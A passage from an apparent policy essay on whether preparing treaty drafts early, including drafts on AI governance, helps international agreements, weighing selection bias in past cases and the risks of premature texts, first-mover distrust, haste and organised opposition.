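Even this count covers only talks that governments have publicly announced. Konken considers the full number of earlier proposals effectively unknowable. Most model texts, including the AI drafts, have not reached announced talks, so their failure rate is likely to be well above 46 percent. A better test would start with a list of drafts, perhaps every treaty text proposed at the United Nations over several decades, and follow what happened to each. Researchers could then compare texts on similar subjects to see whether the more complete ones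 led to agreement sooner.

The cases compared here have the same weakness, because they include several failures but mostly famous ones. India's draft treaty on terrorism is probably a more typical failure, since it had years of work and a powerful trigger behind it but few people outside the field have heard of it.

Drafts also look more influential than they are if governments mostly prepare what they already want. The accident guidelines are a partial exception, because governments wrote them when they did not expect to agree on a treaty soon. The 1999 treaty on terrorist financing is a weaker exception, because France and other leading economies already wanted it, though most governments had shown little urgency about joining before the attacks.

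### When early work backfires

A text written too early can lock in a bad rule, as WHO's 1998 draft regulations would have done with syndrome reporting. Numbers such as compute thresholds can also go out of date, so drafts should keep them separate from the rules that are unlikely to change.

Whoever writes first may also gain an unfair advantage. According to Lechner and Wüthrich, the United States has used its existing trade agreements to set precedents for new ones. Governments know this, so they may distrust a text because of where it comes from. American researchers who want China to consider a draft on AI would do well to write it with Chinese colleagues, even if that takes longer.

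Haste is another risk because it can produce weak agreements, though slow talks can too, as those on autonomous weapons did. The strength of an agreement probably depends more on the least willing of the necessary states than on the speed of the talks. Haste does the most harm to people outside the negotiations, because they have no time to notice how a text will affect them.

Opponents can also prepare, as they did against the pandemic treaty, and an early draft gives them something specific to attack. In the illustrative model, a draft that saves five months is no help if publishing it early cuts a needed state's chance of accepting by about 44 percent. Supporters can lower this risk by privately showing the text to officials in the states that matter and answering their objections before publishing it. But parliaments and the public would then see it late, with little time to change it,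 and could reasonably make the same complaint that other governments made about resolution 1373.
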